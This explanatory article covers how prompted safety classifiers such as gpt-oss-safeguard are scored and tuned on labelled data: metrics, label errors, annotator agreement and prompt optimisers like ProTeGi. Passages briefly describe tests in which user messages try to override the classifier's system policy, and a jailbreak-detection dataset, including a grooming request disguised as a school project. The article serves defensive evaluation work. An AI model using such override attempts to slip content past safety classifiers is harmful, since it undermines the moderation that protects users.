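# Tuning the prompts of safety classifiers on labelled data, and how it goes wrong

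## How a language model classifies content from a written prompt

A safety classifier is a program that sorts content into classes such as "acceptable" and "violating", so that a service can block violating content or send it to a human moderator. Social networks run these classifiers on posts, and companies that offer chatbots run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. The older way to build one is to train a model on thousands of examples that people have labelled. With a large language model, someone can instead describe in ordinary language what counts as a violation and give the model that description along with the item to classify. A language model used this way, without training for that specific task, is a *prompted classifier*, and the description is its *policy prompt*.

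A policy prompt takes minutes to change, and one altered sentence can change the verdict on many items, so a team needs to check whether a new wording is better than the old one. The quick way is to read a few outputs. Prompt tuning on labelled data is slower. The team runs each wording on examples with known answers, counts the errors and uses them to guide the next revision, often with a second language model writing the new text.

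### What goes in and what comes out

The model gpt-oss-safeguard is a convenient example because OpenAI has published both the model and instructions for writing its policies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each takes a policy that the developer has written and the content to classify, and returns a conclusion along with its reasoning. A video-game forum could write a policy about posts that discuss cheating, and a review site could write one about reviews that look fake, without retraining the model.

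OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with ROOST, an organisation that makes open-source safety tools, divides a policy prompt into four parts. The instruction states what the model must do and what form its answer must take. The definitions explain the key terms, and the criteria separate violating from acceptable content. The examples, four to six in the guide's template, are close to the boundary, with some on each side. For example, one of OpenAI's ready-made policies, on dangerous activities and teenagers, allows the question "Where can I buy Benadryl?" (an allergy medicine) but counts it as facilitating a dangerous stunt if the user adds "to try the challenge".

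The policy goes into the system message, the part of the input that the developer controls, and the item goes into the user message. They are kept separate because the item may come from somebody who wants it to pass, and it may contain instructions to the classifier. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents a newer family of models for judging the recorded behaviour of AI agents, uses a similar layout, with the trusted policy in the system instruction and the record in a marked-off, untrusted region. Models do not always follow the system message, however. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports a test in which a user message tried to make the model print a phrase that the system message forbade. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model followed the system message about 73% of the time and the smaller one about 51%, both somewhat worse than the general models from which OpenAI made them. OpenAI ran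 this test in a chat setting, so the figures are only a rough guide to how the models behave when classifying.

The instruction determines the format of the model's output. The simplest format is a single character, 1 for a violation and 0 for none. A longer one adds the identifier of the rule that the item breaks, and the longest also adds a stated confidence, such as "high", and a sentence or two of rationale. OpenAI recommends asking for a rationale because, it says, the model reasons more carefully when it has to give one. The confidence is a word that the model generates, and OpenAI's guide does not tie it to a measured probability of being right. OpenAI also warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not match the policy in the prompt, so a fluent rationale does not prove that the verdict followed from the rule.

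The guide also advises policy writers to avoid "generally" and "usually", state which rule wins when two conflict, and provide a route to human review for ambiguous cases. OpenAI says early testing suggests a policy length of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), although the model gives reasonable output with policies of about 10,000. Putting several policies into one prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. The guide gives no error rates for any of this and tells developers to experiment, which requires a way to score the results.

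### How a trained classifier differs

OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that checks text for harmful content, uses the older method. People write a policy and use it to label thousands of examples by hand, then developers train the classifier until its answers match those labels. The classifier doesn't receive the policy text, so it has to learn the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the rest. If the policy changes, the developers must relabel the examples and retrain the classifier, whereas with a prompted classifier they only need to edit a paragraph.

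The newer method still uses labelled data, but to teach the model the general skill of applying a written policy. OpenAI developed the approach in an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, with a reward for reproducing the judgments of human experts. A developer who has just written a policy still has no evidence of how well the model applies that particular text.

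Classifying from a written prompt is flexible, but OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total compute for safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the content they flag as potentially relevant to Safety Reasoner. Trained classifiers also remain in production elsewhere. For example, OpenAI (2026) has published a model card for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, with sections on its data set and training.

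*LPG* (2026) tested how much a prompted classifier's verdicts depend on the written policy. For items that broke a rule, the experiment removed only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for this kind of checking, switched in only 36%, apparently because it had learned a notion of harm that did not depend on the rule being in the policy. The experiment did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, so its rate is unknown. Still, the results show that an edit to a policy prompt can be clear to human readers without changing the classifier's verdicts.

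### Counting right and wrong verdicts

To measure a prompted classifier, a team needs *reference labels*, verdicts from people or from another model against which it compares the classifier's answers. People dispute some of these labels, but suppose for now that they are correct. Take 200 labelled conversations, of which 40 are harmful and 160 harmless. The share of harmful items, here 20%, is the *prevalence*. A policy prompt flags 34 of the 40 harmful conversations and 16 of the 160 harmless ones. A table of this kind, with the labels on one side and the verdicts on the other, is a *confusion matrix*:

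| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Harmless | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Four rates follow from it.

- *Recall*, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 34/40, or 85%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: 16/160, or 10%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 34/50, or 68%.
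- *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.68 × 0.85 / (0.68 + 0.85), or about 76%.

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because the same 16 wrong flags worsen both. The false-positive rate is measured over all harmless conversations, and precision over all flagged ones. A tenth of the harmless conversations are wrongly flagged, but they would make up nearly a third of a moderator's queue because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones four to one.

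Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 178/200, or 89%. It makes any classifier look better than it is when harm is rare. A prompt that flagged nothing would reach 80% on these conversations with a recall of zero. F1 avoids this problem because it ignores the 144 harmless conversations that the prompt correctly let through. It is also commonly reported; OpenAI, for example, reports F1 scores between 79% and 83% for gpt-oss-safeguard on two public data sets.

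A single number is also attractive because it is easy to follow. In interviews by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, a data scientist who works on content moderation said that her team chose F1 because it was the easiest way to have one number, which people could follow without necessarily knowing what F1 is. But F1 does not show how many of the errors are missed harmful conversations and how many are harmless conversations flagged by mistake. A different prompt that caught only 27 of the 40 harmful conversations, but flagged just 4 harmless ones, would also have an F1 of about 76%. It would miss 13 harmful conversations where the first prompt missed 6, so a service that screens for threats of suicide would not consider the two prompts equally good.

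### Why reading outputs by eye is a weak test

Most people who write prompts do not begin with a table like this. They try a wording, look at some answers and adjust. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, an early study of this habit by Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), covered people without expertise in AI, and its subtitle says that they "Try (and Fail)" to design prompts. Models have changed a great deal since, so the study is now mostly of historical interest, but professionals turned out to work in a similar way. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 developers for *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts* and called their way of revising prompts "rapid and unsystematic". When something went wrong, several of them tried random changes until the fault disappeared. Fixes could introduce new errors, and new requirements sometimes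 made the model ignore older instructions. One developer described having something that seemed really good, then finding it terrible on a completely different set of inputs.

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), 37 non-programmers built personal moderation filters by labelling examples, writing rules or prompting a language model. Prompting performed best, but participants had difficulty refining their filters with all three methods. Some of those who were prompting resorted to pasting examples into the prompt or writing it as a list of rules.

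One problem with checking a prompt by reading a few outputs is that the sample may contain no errors. If a prompt gives the wrong verdict on 5% of items and someone reads 20 outputs picked at random, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With an error rate of 10%, the chance is still about 12%. A reader who finds no errors in 20 outputs can rule out only error rates above about 14% with 95% confidence. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error from the 5% prompt, the reader would need 59 outputs, and one error is a poor basis for comparing two wordings.

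Missed harm is even harder to find by this method. In the example of the 200 conversations, the prompt missed 6 harmful ones, which is 3% of the total. A reader who drew 20 outputs at random from a long stream with the same mix would have a 54% chance of seeing no missed harm. Reading only the flagged items does not help, because the missed conversations were not flagged.

Informal testing seems a reasonable way to start on a prompt, but a safety classifier's errors should also be counted. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, and 12 said they started with "vibe checks", unstructured trials in which they go by feel. The researchers regard these checks as necessary adaptations to the unpredictability of language models, and object to treating them as mere bad method. One participant used them to work out what he should look for before he generated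 a larger, more orderly batch of outputs. Reading is also how people discover gaps that a score would not reveal, such as a policy having no rule for song lyrics. But only one of the 19 had classification as the main task. Most of the others worked on things like chatbots, summaries and search, where there may be no single right answer to count. A safety classifier's verdict either matches the label or does not, so the main excuse for not counting errors doesn't apply.

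### Optimisation, validation and test sets

A team that revises a prompt in response to the errors it counts needs separate examples to test the result, so the standard practice is to divide the labelled examples into three sets. A person or an *optimiser model* (a language model that proposes new wordings) looks at the wrong verdicts in the *optimisation set* and drafts changes to the prompt. The team then scores each candidate prompt on the *validation set* and chooses the best one. It scores the final prompt once on the *test set*, which plays no part in rewriting or choosing, to estimate how well the prompt will do on items that did not influence its wording.

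With 600 labelled conversations, a team might put 200 in each of the optimisation, validation and test sets. Suppose it studies the errors in the optimisation set, writes ten candidate prompts, keeps the one with the highest F1 on the validation set, and runs only that prompt on the test set. The test score is the one to publish, because the team chose the prompt for its high validation score, which makes that score less trustworthy.

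People often call a labelled set "held out" when they mean only that the model wasn't trained on it. That definition is often good enough for a trained classifier, because examples influence the result mainly through training. It doesn't work for a prompted classifier, because the model's weights stay fixed while the prompt changes. Every labelled set would count as held out, including the one whose errors the team has been reading. A set's role depends on how the team uses it, so if the team picks the best of ten wordings by their scores on the "test set", it is using that set for validation and still needs a separate test set.

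Suppose the team reads the 6 harmful conversations that its prompt missed among the 200, adds a sentence to the policy for each, and runs the new prompt on the same 200. Recall might well rise from 85% to 100%. That would show that the new sentences work on the six conversations the team wrote them for. To learn whether they also catch other harmful conversations, the team would have to label conversations it had not yet looked at.

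## Where the labels come from and what errors they carry

Labelling a conversation means deciding whether it breaks the policy, and people often disagree about that. Tuning treats each label as the right answer, so mistakes in the labels can end up in the prompt.

### From policy text to label

A team usually begins by expanding its policy into guidelines for annotators, the people who assign the labels. If the policy forbids encouraging self-harm, for example, the guidelines might explain how to label a song lyric, a joke between friends or a user quoting somebody else. Several annotators then rate each item separately. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes three to five annotators per item as common practice. Whoever builds the data set usually merges their ratings into one label before releasing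 it. The simplest way to do this is by majority vote. A team may also send disputed items to a policy expert for a final decision, a step called adjudication.

A majority vote works well when most people would give the same answer. If 90% of suitable annotators would call a conversation harmful, a panel of three chosen at random will reach the opposite verdict only about 3% of the time. If only 60% would call it harmful, a panel of three will reach the opposite verdict 35% of the time, and a panel of five 32% of the time. Items near the boundary of a policy therefore get the least stable labels, and these are also the items a new prompt wording is most likely to affect.

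Experts are expensive, so teams try to use them sparingly. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) mentions statistical models that weight each labeller's votes by reliability and can estimate how many non-expert votes are worth one expert judgement. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), the blogger joejoe1313 summarises a method from Google in which a language model labels a large pool of examples, clustering finds where the two classes overlap, and only the examples in the overlap go to experts. This saves a lot of expert time, but an item the model mislabels may never reach an expert if it lies far from the overlap.

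A label is correct only under a particular policy. *AprielGuard* (2025) lists several public safety data sets, including one whose labels follow the categories of OpenAI's Moderation API. If a team with a different policy tuned its prompt on that set, it would be fitting the prompt to OpenAI's rules. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) avoided this problem by relabelling all three of its public data sets, including the widely used BeaverTails, because its criteria differed from those used for the existing labels.

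### Agreement beyond chance

Before trusting the labels, a team can check how often two annotators agree. Suppose that annotators A and B each label the same 200 conversations:

| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| A: harmless | 12 | 148 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

They agree on 176 conversations, or 88%. Much of that agreement would occur even if they labelled at random, because both call most conversations harmless. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Each annotator chooses "harmful" 20% of the time, so by chance they would both say "harmful" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of conversations and both say "harmless" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which makes 68% in total. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved above chance by the most they could have achieved:

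κ = (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Now suppose harm is rarer. Each annotator flags 16 conversations, and only 4 of these are the same. They still agree on 88% of the 200 conversations, but kappa falls to about 0.18. They agreed on only 4 of the 28 conversations that at least one of them flagged, so the low kappa describes how they handle harmful content better than the 88% does.

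No kappa value is generally accepted as good enough. On one common scale, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement, but the scale's boundaries are a matter of opinion, and kappa also depends on how common each class is. Kappa is most useful for comparing levels of agreement on the same items. If a classifier agrees with each annotator about as well as the annotators agree with each other, further tuning may only fit it to one person's habits. A low kappa between annotators can also mean that the policy is unclear, which the team should fix before tuning. A high kappa shows that the annotators are consistent, but they may all have misread the policy in the same way.

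### More items or more raters

A team that can pay for 1,000 ratings could label 1,000 conversations once each, or 50 conversations 20 times each. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*. They built a simulator that generates ratings from a group of humans and outputs from two machines. Machine A's answers follow the same distribution as the humans' answers, while machine B's follow it with added noise, so A is better by design. The simulator scores both machines against the human ratings many times, then estimates how likely a gap this large between their scores would be if the machines were equally good. The researchers called a comparison reliable when this probability, the p-value, was at most 0.05.

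They fitted the simulator to five sets of human ratings:

- Toxicity, with 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters.
- DICES, with 350 chatbot conversations that 123 raters judged for safety.
- D3code, with 4,554 items that 4,309 raters from 21 countries judged for offensiveness.
- JobsQ1 and JobsQ3, the answers to two different questions about a collection of 2,000 job-related tweets.

The researchers varied the total budget from 100 to 50,000 ratings and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. For every data set, at least one way of scoring the machines gave a reliable comparison with 1,000 ratings or fewer, and the smallest budget that achieved this almost always involved more than ten raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), the researchers' own plain-language account, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

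But the result depends heavily on the score. The table gives the smallest reliable budget at one noise level, and the number of raters per item that produced the lowest p-value at that budget. Accuracy means agreement with the majority vote. Total variation is the distance between the distributions of human and machine answers. For example, if 60% of people call a comment toxic and a machine does so in 75% of its answers, the distance is 0.15.

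| Data set | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| JobsQ1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| JobsQ3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

When accuracy was the metric, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five data sets. In one set of simulations on the Toxicity data, with 2,500 ratings in total, the better machine had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs with one rater per item, 65% with ten and 23% with 250. That percentage falls partly because a fixed total of ratings covers fewer items when each item has more raters. The simulator also takes a majority over each machine's answers, which hides much of the worse machine's noise.

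The advice to use more than ten raters therefore applies mainly to teams that want to compare a classifier with the full range of human opinion. Most teams that tune a policy prompt compare one verdict with one label, which is closer to what the accuracy columns measure. The total-variation results also correspond to very few items. A budget of 1,000 ratings at 120 per item covers about eight comments, too few to check a policy with a dozen rules. The simulator spreads machine B's noise at random, whereas a real prompt may fail on one kind of content that is missing from those eight comments. Pandita and colleagues had no budget to test their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

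Their 2026 follow-up weakens the case for using few raters. The original simulator treated ratings of different items as independent, although the same person normally rates many items and brings the same leanings to each. Pandita and colleagues instead resampled real ratings, keeping track of who gave each one. On DICES, a reliable comparison took 5,000 ratings for accuracy and 2,500 for F1, both with 40 raters per conversation. Precision was still unreliable at 50,000. These figures are for a machine B with 30% of its responses altered at random. At 20%, accuracy and recall were not reliable at any budget tested. Two wordings of a policy prompt may well differ by less than that.

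On Toxicity, one rater per comment was still best for accuracy, precision, recall and F1. But when the researchers cut DICES to five raters, its results resembled those for Toxicity, which the researchers suggest may be because both had few raters. Other work is also divided. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item can make better use of a fixed budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice, although its data had only three ratings per item. A reasonable compromise for prompt tuning is to spend most of the budget on rating many items, and to have a larger panel rate a small sample to show where people disagree.

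### What wrong labels do to a tuned prompt

Suppose 8% of the labels on 200 conversations are wrong, with the errors scattered at random. A perfect classifier would disagree with 16 labels and score 92%. If a tuned prompt scores 95% on the same conversations, it matches 190 labels. Only 184 are correct, so it must agree with at least 6 wrong ones. Those verdicts are mistakes, and if the team tuned the prompt on these conversations, they probably came from fitting the prompt to the wrong labels.

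The effect on recall is larger when harm is rare. Suppose 40 of the conversations are harmful and 160 are harmless. An 8% error rate gives about 3 harmful conversations the label "harmless" and about 13 harmless ones the label "harmful". The data set then has 50 conversations labelled harmful, of which only 37 really are. A perfect classifier would have a measured recall of 37/50, or 74%, and an F1 of about 82%. Although every verdict was right, a team seeing these scores might conclude that its prompt was missing a quarter of the harm and make the policy stricter.

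When a label is wrong, the optimiser model treats a correct verdict as an error to fix. If a prompt is actually correct on 89% of the 200 conversations, it will disagree with about 34 labels, and about 14 of those labels will be wrong. If its actual accuracy rises to 95%, it will disagree with about 24 labels, of which about 15 will be wrong. As the prompt improves, the share of disagreements caused by label errors therefore grows from about 40% to more than 60%, so late in tuning the optimiser model may mostly be trying to explain labelling mistakes.

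Random errors have no common pattern, so a prompt can usually match them only by making odd exceptions for individual conversations. These exceptions are unlikely to help on the validation set, where the errors fall on different conversations. Systematic errors are more dangerous because a single rule in the prompt can reproduce them. Suppose the policy allows people to quote an insult to report it, but the annotators overlooked that provision and labelled all 16 such conversations as harmful. A prompt that followed the policy correctly would again score 92%. The optimiser model could raise the score to 100% by adding "Flag any message that contains an insult, even in quotation marks".

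That rule would also raise the score on the validation and test sets, because the same annotators labelled them from the same guidelines. Keeping the sets separate therefore doesn't expose the error. To find it, someone who knows the policy has to check whether each new rule in the prompt belongs there, or relabel a sample without seeing the existing labels.

### Labels made by another model

Human labels are slow to collect, especially for rare kinds of harm. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) work at Google on advertisements that become offensive only alongside a particular search query. They list the rarity of offensive content and the high cost of human labelling among their main difficulties. A language model can label thousands of items in the time a person needs for a few, so a team can tune a small, cheap classifier to match a larger model's verdicts.

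When a larger model supplies the labels, the classifier's score measures its agreement with that model. Suppose the larger model is right on 90% of items and the tuned classifier agrees with it on 95%. For a yes-or-no verdict, the classifier's true accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on which of the two was right when they disagreed. If they agreed on every item, the classifier's accuracy would be exactly 90%, because it would have copied every mistake. A larger model that misreads a rule is also likely to misread it each time, and a tuned prompt can learn such systematic errors most easily.

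Two models that share training data or come from the same developer may also make the same mistakes before any tuning. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that claimed GPT-4 could ace the exams for a computing degree at MIT. Critics debunked the claim within hours, partly because GPT-4 had graded its own answers.

A panel of several models helps less than one might expect. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 98% of the time, but only 80% if they all made the same mistakes. Kohli (2026) measured how far such panels fall short of independent voting by testing nine leading language models from seven families on data with 100 human annotations per item. The task was to judge how one sentence bears on another, so the results may not apply directly to safety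 policies. Model-made labels are still useful for finding candidates and for checking large numbers of easy items, but a team needs some expert labels to know how often the labelling model is wrong.

### When people change their minds about the policy

The best argument for relying on human judgement is that people often do not know exactly what they mean by a violation until they see examples. If so, labels collected in advance may reflect a standard that nobody would defend after seeing the outputs. This account has so far assumed instead that the policy settles the correct label and that annotators either find it or miss it.

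In a 2024 study, Shankar and colleagues saw people change their criteria as they graded a language model's outputs. Nine professionals used EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built that uses a person's grades to choose automatic checks for such outputs. The model's task was to extract the names of things such as companies from 100 tweets, and participants marked its outputs as good or bad. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns. Another participant, deciding whether to accept "Nike" when the tweet had "#Nike", remarked that "it's hard to know until you see it".

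Shankar and colleagues use the term *criteria drift* for the way people change their grading criteria as they see more outputs. Several participants went back to change earlier grades, while one gave bad grades to outputs they did not think were bad, to stay consistent. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs in front of them. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they find common errors, and to courts, where new cases raise new questions about old rules. They also question whether there is always a "ground truth" to collect.

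The study was small, used models that are now old, and did not concern content moderation. Its participants also invented their own criteria, whereas a safety team usually starts with a written policy. Still, annotators will meet cases that the policy's writers did not foresee. If those cases change how annotators interpret the policy, an optimiser model that works from fixed labels will keep fitting the prompt to the old interpretation.

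The policy can change between rounds of tuning, as long as it stays the same during each round. When annotators find a gap, the team revises the policy, relabels the affected items in all three sets, and tunes again. It must also rescore the old prompt on the new labels, since otherwise a change in score could come from the labels. Shankar and colleagues themselves suggest asking people to reassess outputs after the criteria change.

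Relabelling can also inflate measured accuracy if reviewers look only at the examples where the classifier disagrees with the label. Suppose a classifier's verdicts match 178 of 200 labels, and reviewers decide that it was right in 10 of the 22 disagreements and change those labels. Accuracy rises from 89% to 94% although the prompt is the same. Some of those corrections may be justified, but the reviewers never checked the 178 agreements, where the label and the verdict could both be wrong. The participants who relaxed their proper-noun rule show how easily people can move a standard towards what a model already does. Reviewers should therefore work without seeing the classifier's verdict, and their batch should include a random sample of the agreements.

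Relabelling the data after a policy change takes much longer than editing a prompt. With 600 conversations and three annotators for each, a full relabelling requires 1,800 new ratings, even if only one sentence of the policy changed. A team can reduce the work by relabelling only the conversations that the sentence could affect, as long as it selects them by subject rather than by whether the classifier got them wrong.

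## How labelled mistakes are used to rewrite a prompt

Once a team has labels it trusts, it can use the classifier's mistakes to revise the prompt, either by hand or with an automatic method that drafts and scores many wordings.

### The search problem

Let p be a policy prompt and f(p, x) the verdict that the model gives on item x when it follows that prompt. The labelled set has n items, x₁ to xₙ, with labels y₁ to yₙ, and a function m scores each verdict against its label. The team wants the prompt with the highest average score:

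p* = argmaxₚ (1/n) Σᵢ m(f(p, xᵢ), yᵢ)

"Argmax" means the p that makes the expression largest. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, state the problem in this form, but their version also covers programs that chain several prompts together. If m is 1 when the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, the average is accuracy. F1 depends on the totals in the confusion matrix, so a team that tunes for F1 calculates one score for the whole set instead of averaging scores for each item.

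The labelled set represents items the team has not seen. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the goal as the highest expected score on items from the same source, and limits how many times the optimiser may run the system.

Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, and a training program can calculate which way to move each one to reduce the error. There is no such calculation for replacing one sentence of a prompt with another, so an optimiser has to test each new wording by scoring its results. This is slower, but it only requires a model that accepts and returns text, so a team can tune prompts for a commercial model without access to its weights.

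A tuning method can't try every wording. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2500 possible texts of 500 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, and scoring each one on 200 items takes 200 calls to the model. A practical method needs a good source of new wordings and a way to discard the bad ones with few calls. OPRO, an early method, shows the optimiser model a list of previous prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. Other methods also show it the mistakes those prompts made.

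### ProTeGi: criticise, edit, select

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced a method of this second kind. They called it ProTeGi, short for Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients. Each round has five steps, shown here with the settings from their experiments:

1. *Sample errors.* ProTeGi runs the current prompt on 64 labelled items, collects the wrong verdicts and takes them in groups of four.
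2. *Criticise.* A language model reads the prompt and one group of mistakes, and gives four reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
3. *Edit.* For each reason, the model writes a new prompt that is meant to fix that problem.
4. *Paraphrase.* The model rewords each new prompt twice while trying to keep its meaning.
5. *Select.* ProTeGi estimates how well the candidates perform and keeps the best four, which become the starting prompts for the next round.

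One group of four mistakes gives four edited prompts and eight paraphrases, or 12 candidates. To reduce model calls, ProTeGi picks eight candidates at random for each starting prompt, so four starting prompts produce 32 candidates. Keeping several prompts from round to round, called *beam search*, leaves other wordings to develop if the best one cannot be improved.

The "gradients" in the name are the criticisms from step 2. In ordinary training, the gradient shows how to change the weights to reduce the error, while here the criticism suggests how to change the prompt. The comparison is loose because a program calculates a numerical gradient from the model itself, whereas a criticism is another model's guess about what went wrong.

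Scoring all 32 candidates on every labelled item would be wasteful when some are obviously bad. ProTeGi scores them on small random samples and spends more calls on those that look promising or that it has hardly tested. In one version, the next prompt to test is the one with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln t / N)

where Q is the prompt's estimated score so far, N is the number of items it has been through, t is the number of sampling rounds so far, and c controls how much to favour little-tested prompts. Pryzant and colleagues set c to 2. Suppose that after 20 rounds one prompt has a score of 0.80 from 40 items and another has 0.75 from 10. Their values are about 1.35 and 1.84, so ProTeGi tests the second one next, in case its lower score was bad luck.

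### One round on a harassment policy

Suppose a team starts with this sentence in its harassment policy:

> Flag any message that insults, threatens or demeans a person.

The classifier flags the message "A boy in my class keeps calling me a worthless pig. How do I report him?" The label is "harmless", because the policy is meant to cover people who harass others, and this person is asking for help. The same group of mistakes includes messages from a moderator who quotes a banned user to explain the ban, a user who copies out a threat they received, and someone who asks whether "clown" is an insult.

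The optimiser model reads the four mistakes and replies that the prompt asks whether a message contains an insult, but not whether its author is using the insult against anyone. From this it drafts two new wordings. Candidate A is short:

> Flag any message that insults, threatens or demeans a person, unless the insult is quoted.

Candidate B describes what the author is doing:

> Flag a message if its author insults, threatens or demeans a person. Do not flag an insult or threat that the author repeats only to report it, ask for help or discuss it. If the author also uses the words to attack someone, flag the message.

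The team scores the old prompt and both candidates on a validation set of 40 harmful and 160 harmless conversations, with these invented results:

| Prompt | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old wording | 34 | 16 | 76% |
| Candidate A | 27 | 5 | 75% |
| Candidate B | 33 | 8 | 81% |

Candidate A removes most of the false positives, but it lets through messages that harass a classmate, such as "Everyone says 'Anna is a worthless pig'". Candidate B halves the false positives and misses one more harmful conversation than the old wording. If the team chose by F1, it would keep B. If it cared much more about missed harassment than about false positives, it might keep the old wording.

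The optimiser model received only four mistakes, all false positives, so its input didn't show how candidate A would classify harmful messages. The team learned this only when it scored the candidates on both harmful and harmless conversations.

### What ProTeGi achieved

Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi on four classification tasks, two of which are close to safety work. One was detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get an AI system to break its own rules, in 452 messages in several languages. Another was detecting hate speech in 997 English comments. The other two were detecting lies in 4,000 political statements and sarcasm in 10,000 Arabic comments. For each task, the researchers drew 50 examples for development and 150 for testing. Most of the experiments used a January 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so the scores are out of date.

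ProTeGi improved on the original prompts by 15.3% on average and by up to 31%. But the original prompts were easy to improve. Machine-learning engineers had written them in one quick pass, and the one for hate speech was just "Is the following text hate speech?" The researchers also reported the highest test score among the final candidates. This amounts to using the test set to choose the prompt, so the gains are probably somewhat too large.

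Another method repeatedly paraphrases the prompt and keeps the versions that score best, without using the mistakes. When both methods could generate the same number of candidates, ProTeGi was ahead by only 3.9% on average, so most of the improvement over the original prompt seems to have come from trying many wordings and keeping the best. In a larger experiment with 12 repetitions and few test calls per candidate, ProTeGi's accuracy on jailbreaks was 81%, against 76% for paraphrasing. On the other three tasks, its advantage was one or two percentage points.

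The researchers ran six rounds, but performance on all four tasks peaked after about three. They suggest that the later prompts were starting to fit the examples used for tuning, or that the search had got stuck. The way ProTeGi divided test calls among candidate prompts also mattered. With about 50 calls per candidate, F1 on jailbreaks was 0.77 when it divided them equally and 0.85 when it used the formula above.

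Some published rewrites show why a criticism can't be trusted until the new prompt has been scored. One message in the jailbreak set asked for common child-grooming techniques "for my school project", and the classifier failed to flag it. The language model criticised the prompt for focusing too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the new prompt asked the classifier to decide whether a message was related to child grooming. That would fix the mistake, but the classifier would no longer be looking for jailbreaks. In another example, the original prompt told the classifier to answer "Yes" if a political statement was a lie. The rewrite told it to answer "Yes" if the statement was true, which reversed the meaning of every label. Both new prompts read well, but either should score badly on a varied set of examples.

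### MIPROv2: instructions and worked examples together

ProTeGi changes only the instructions. In the experiments, each prompt also contained two worked examples, which the researchers picked at random and did not change. A policy prompt usually includes examples near the boundary, so a team might also want to know which examples to use.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues developed MIPRO, which searches for instructions and worked examples together. It first runs the model on labelled items and saves the ones the model gets right, with any reasoning it produced, as possible worked examples. Next, an optimiser model drafts a set of instructions, using a summary of the data, a description of the program and some of the saved examples. Finally, MIPRO looks for the best combination of an instruction and a set of examples. A later version, MIPROv2, is available in DSPy, an open-source framework for building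 programs out of calls to language models.

As Agrawal and colleagues configured it, MIPROv2 drafts 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples. For a single prompt that makes 324 combinations, and scoring all of them on 200 items would take 64,800 calls. Instead, MIPROv2 uses *Bayesian optimisation*: it tries some combinations on small batches and fits a statistical model that predicts which others are likely to do well. From time to time it scores the leading combination on the full set, and at the end returns the best of those it has scored in full. This search can find good combinations among the drafts, but it doesn't improve the drafts themselves.

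MIPRO therefore learns largely from what the model already gets right. This could be a weakness for safety classifiers, because the cases a policy writer most wants to illustrate are often the ones the classifier gets wrong, and those don't become worked examples. A stronger model can supply correct answers to some of them. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues did this for two of their harder tasks.

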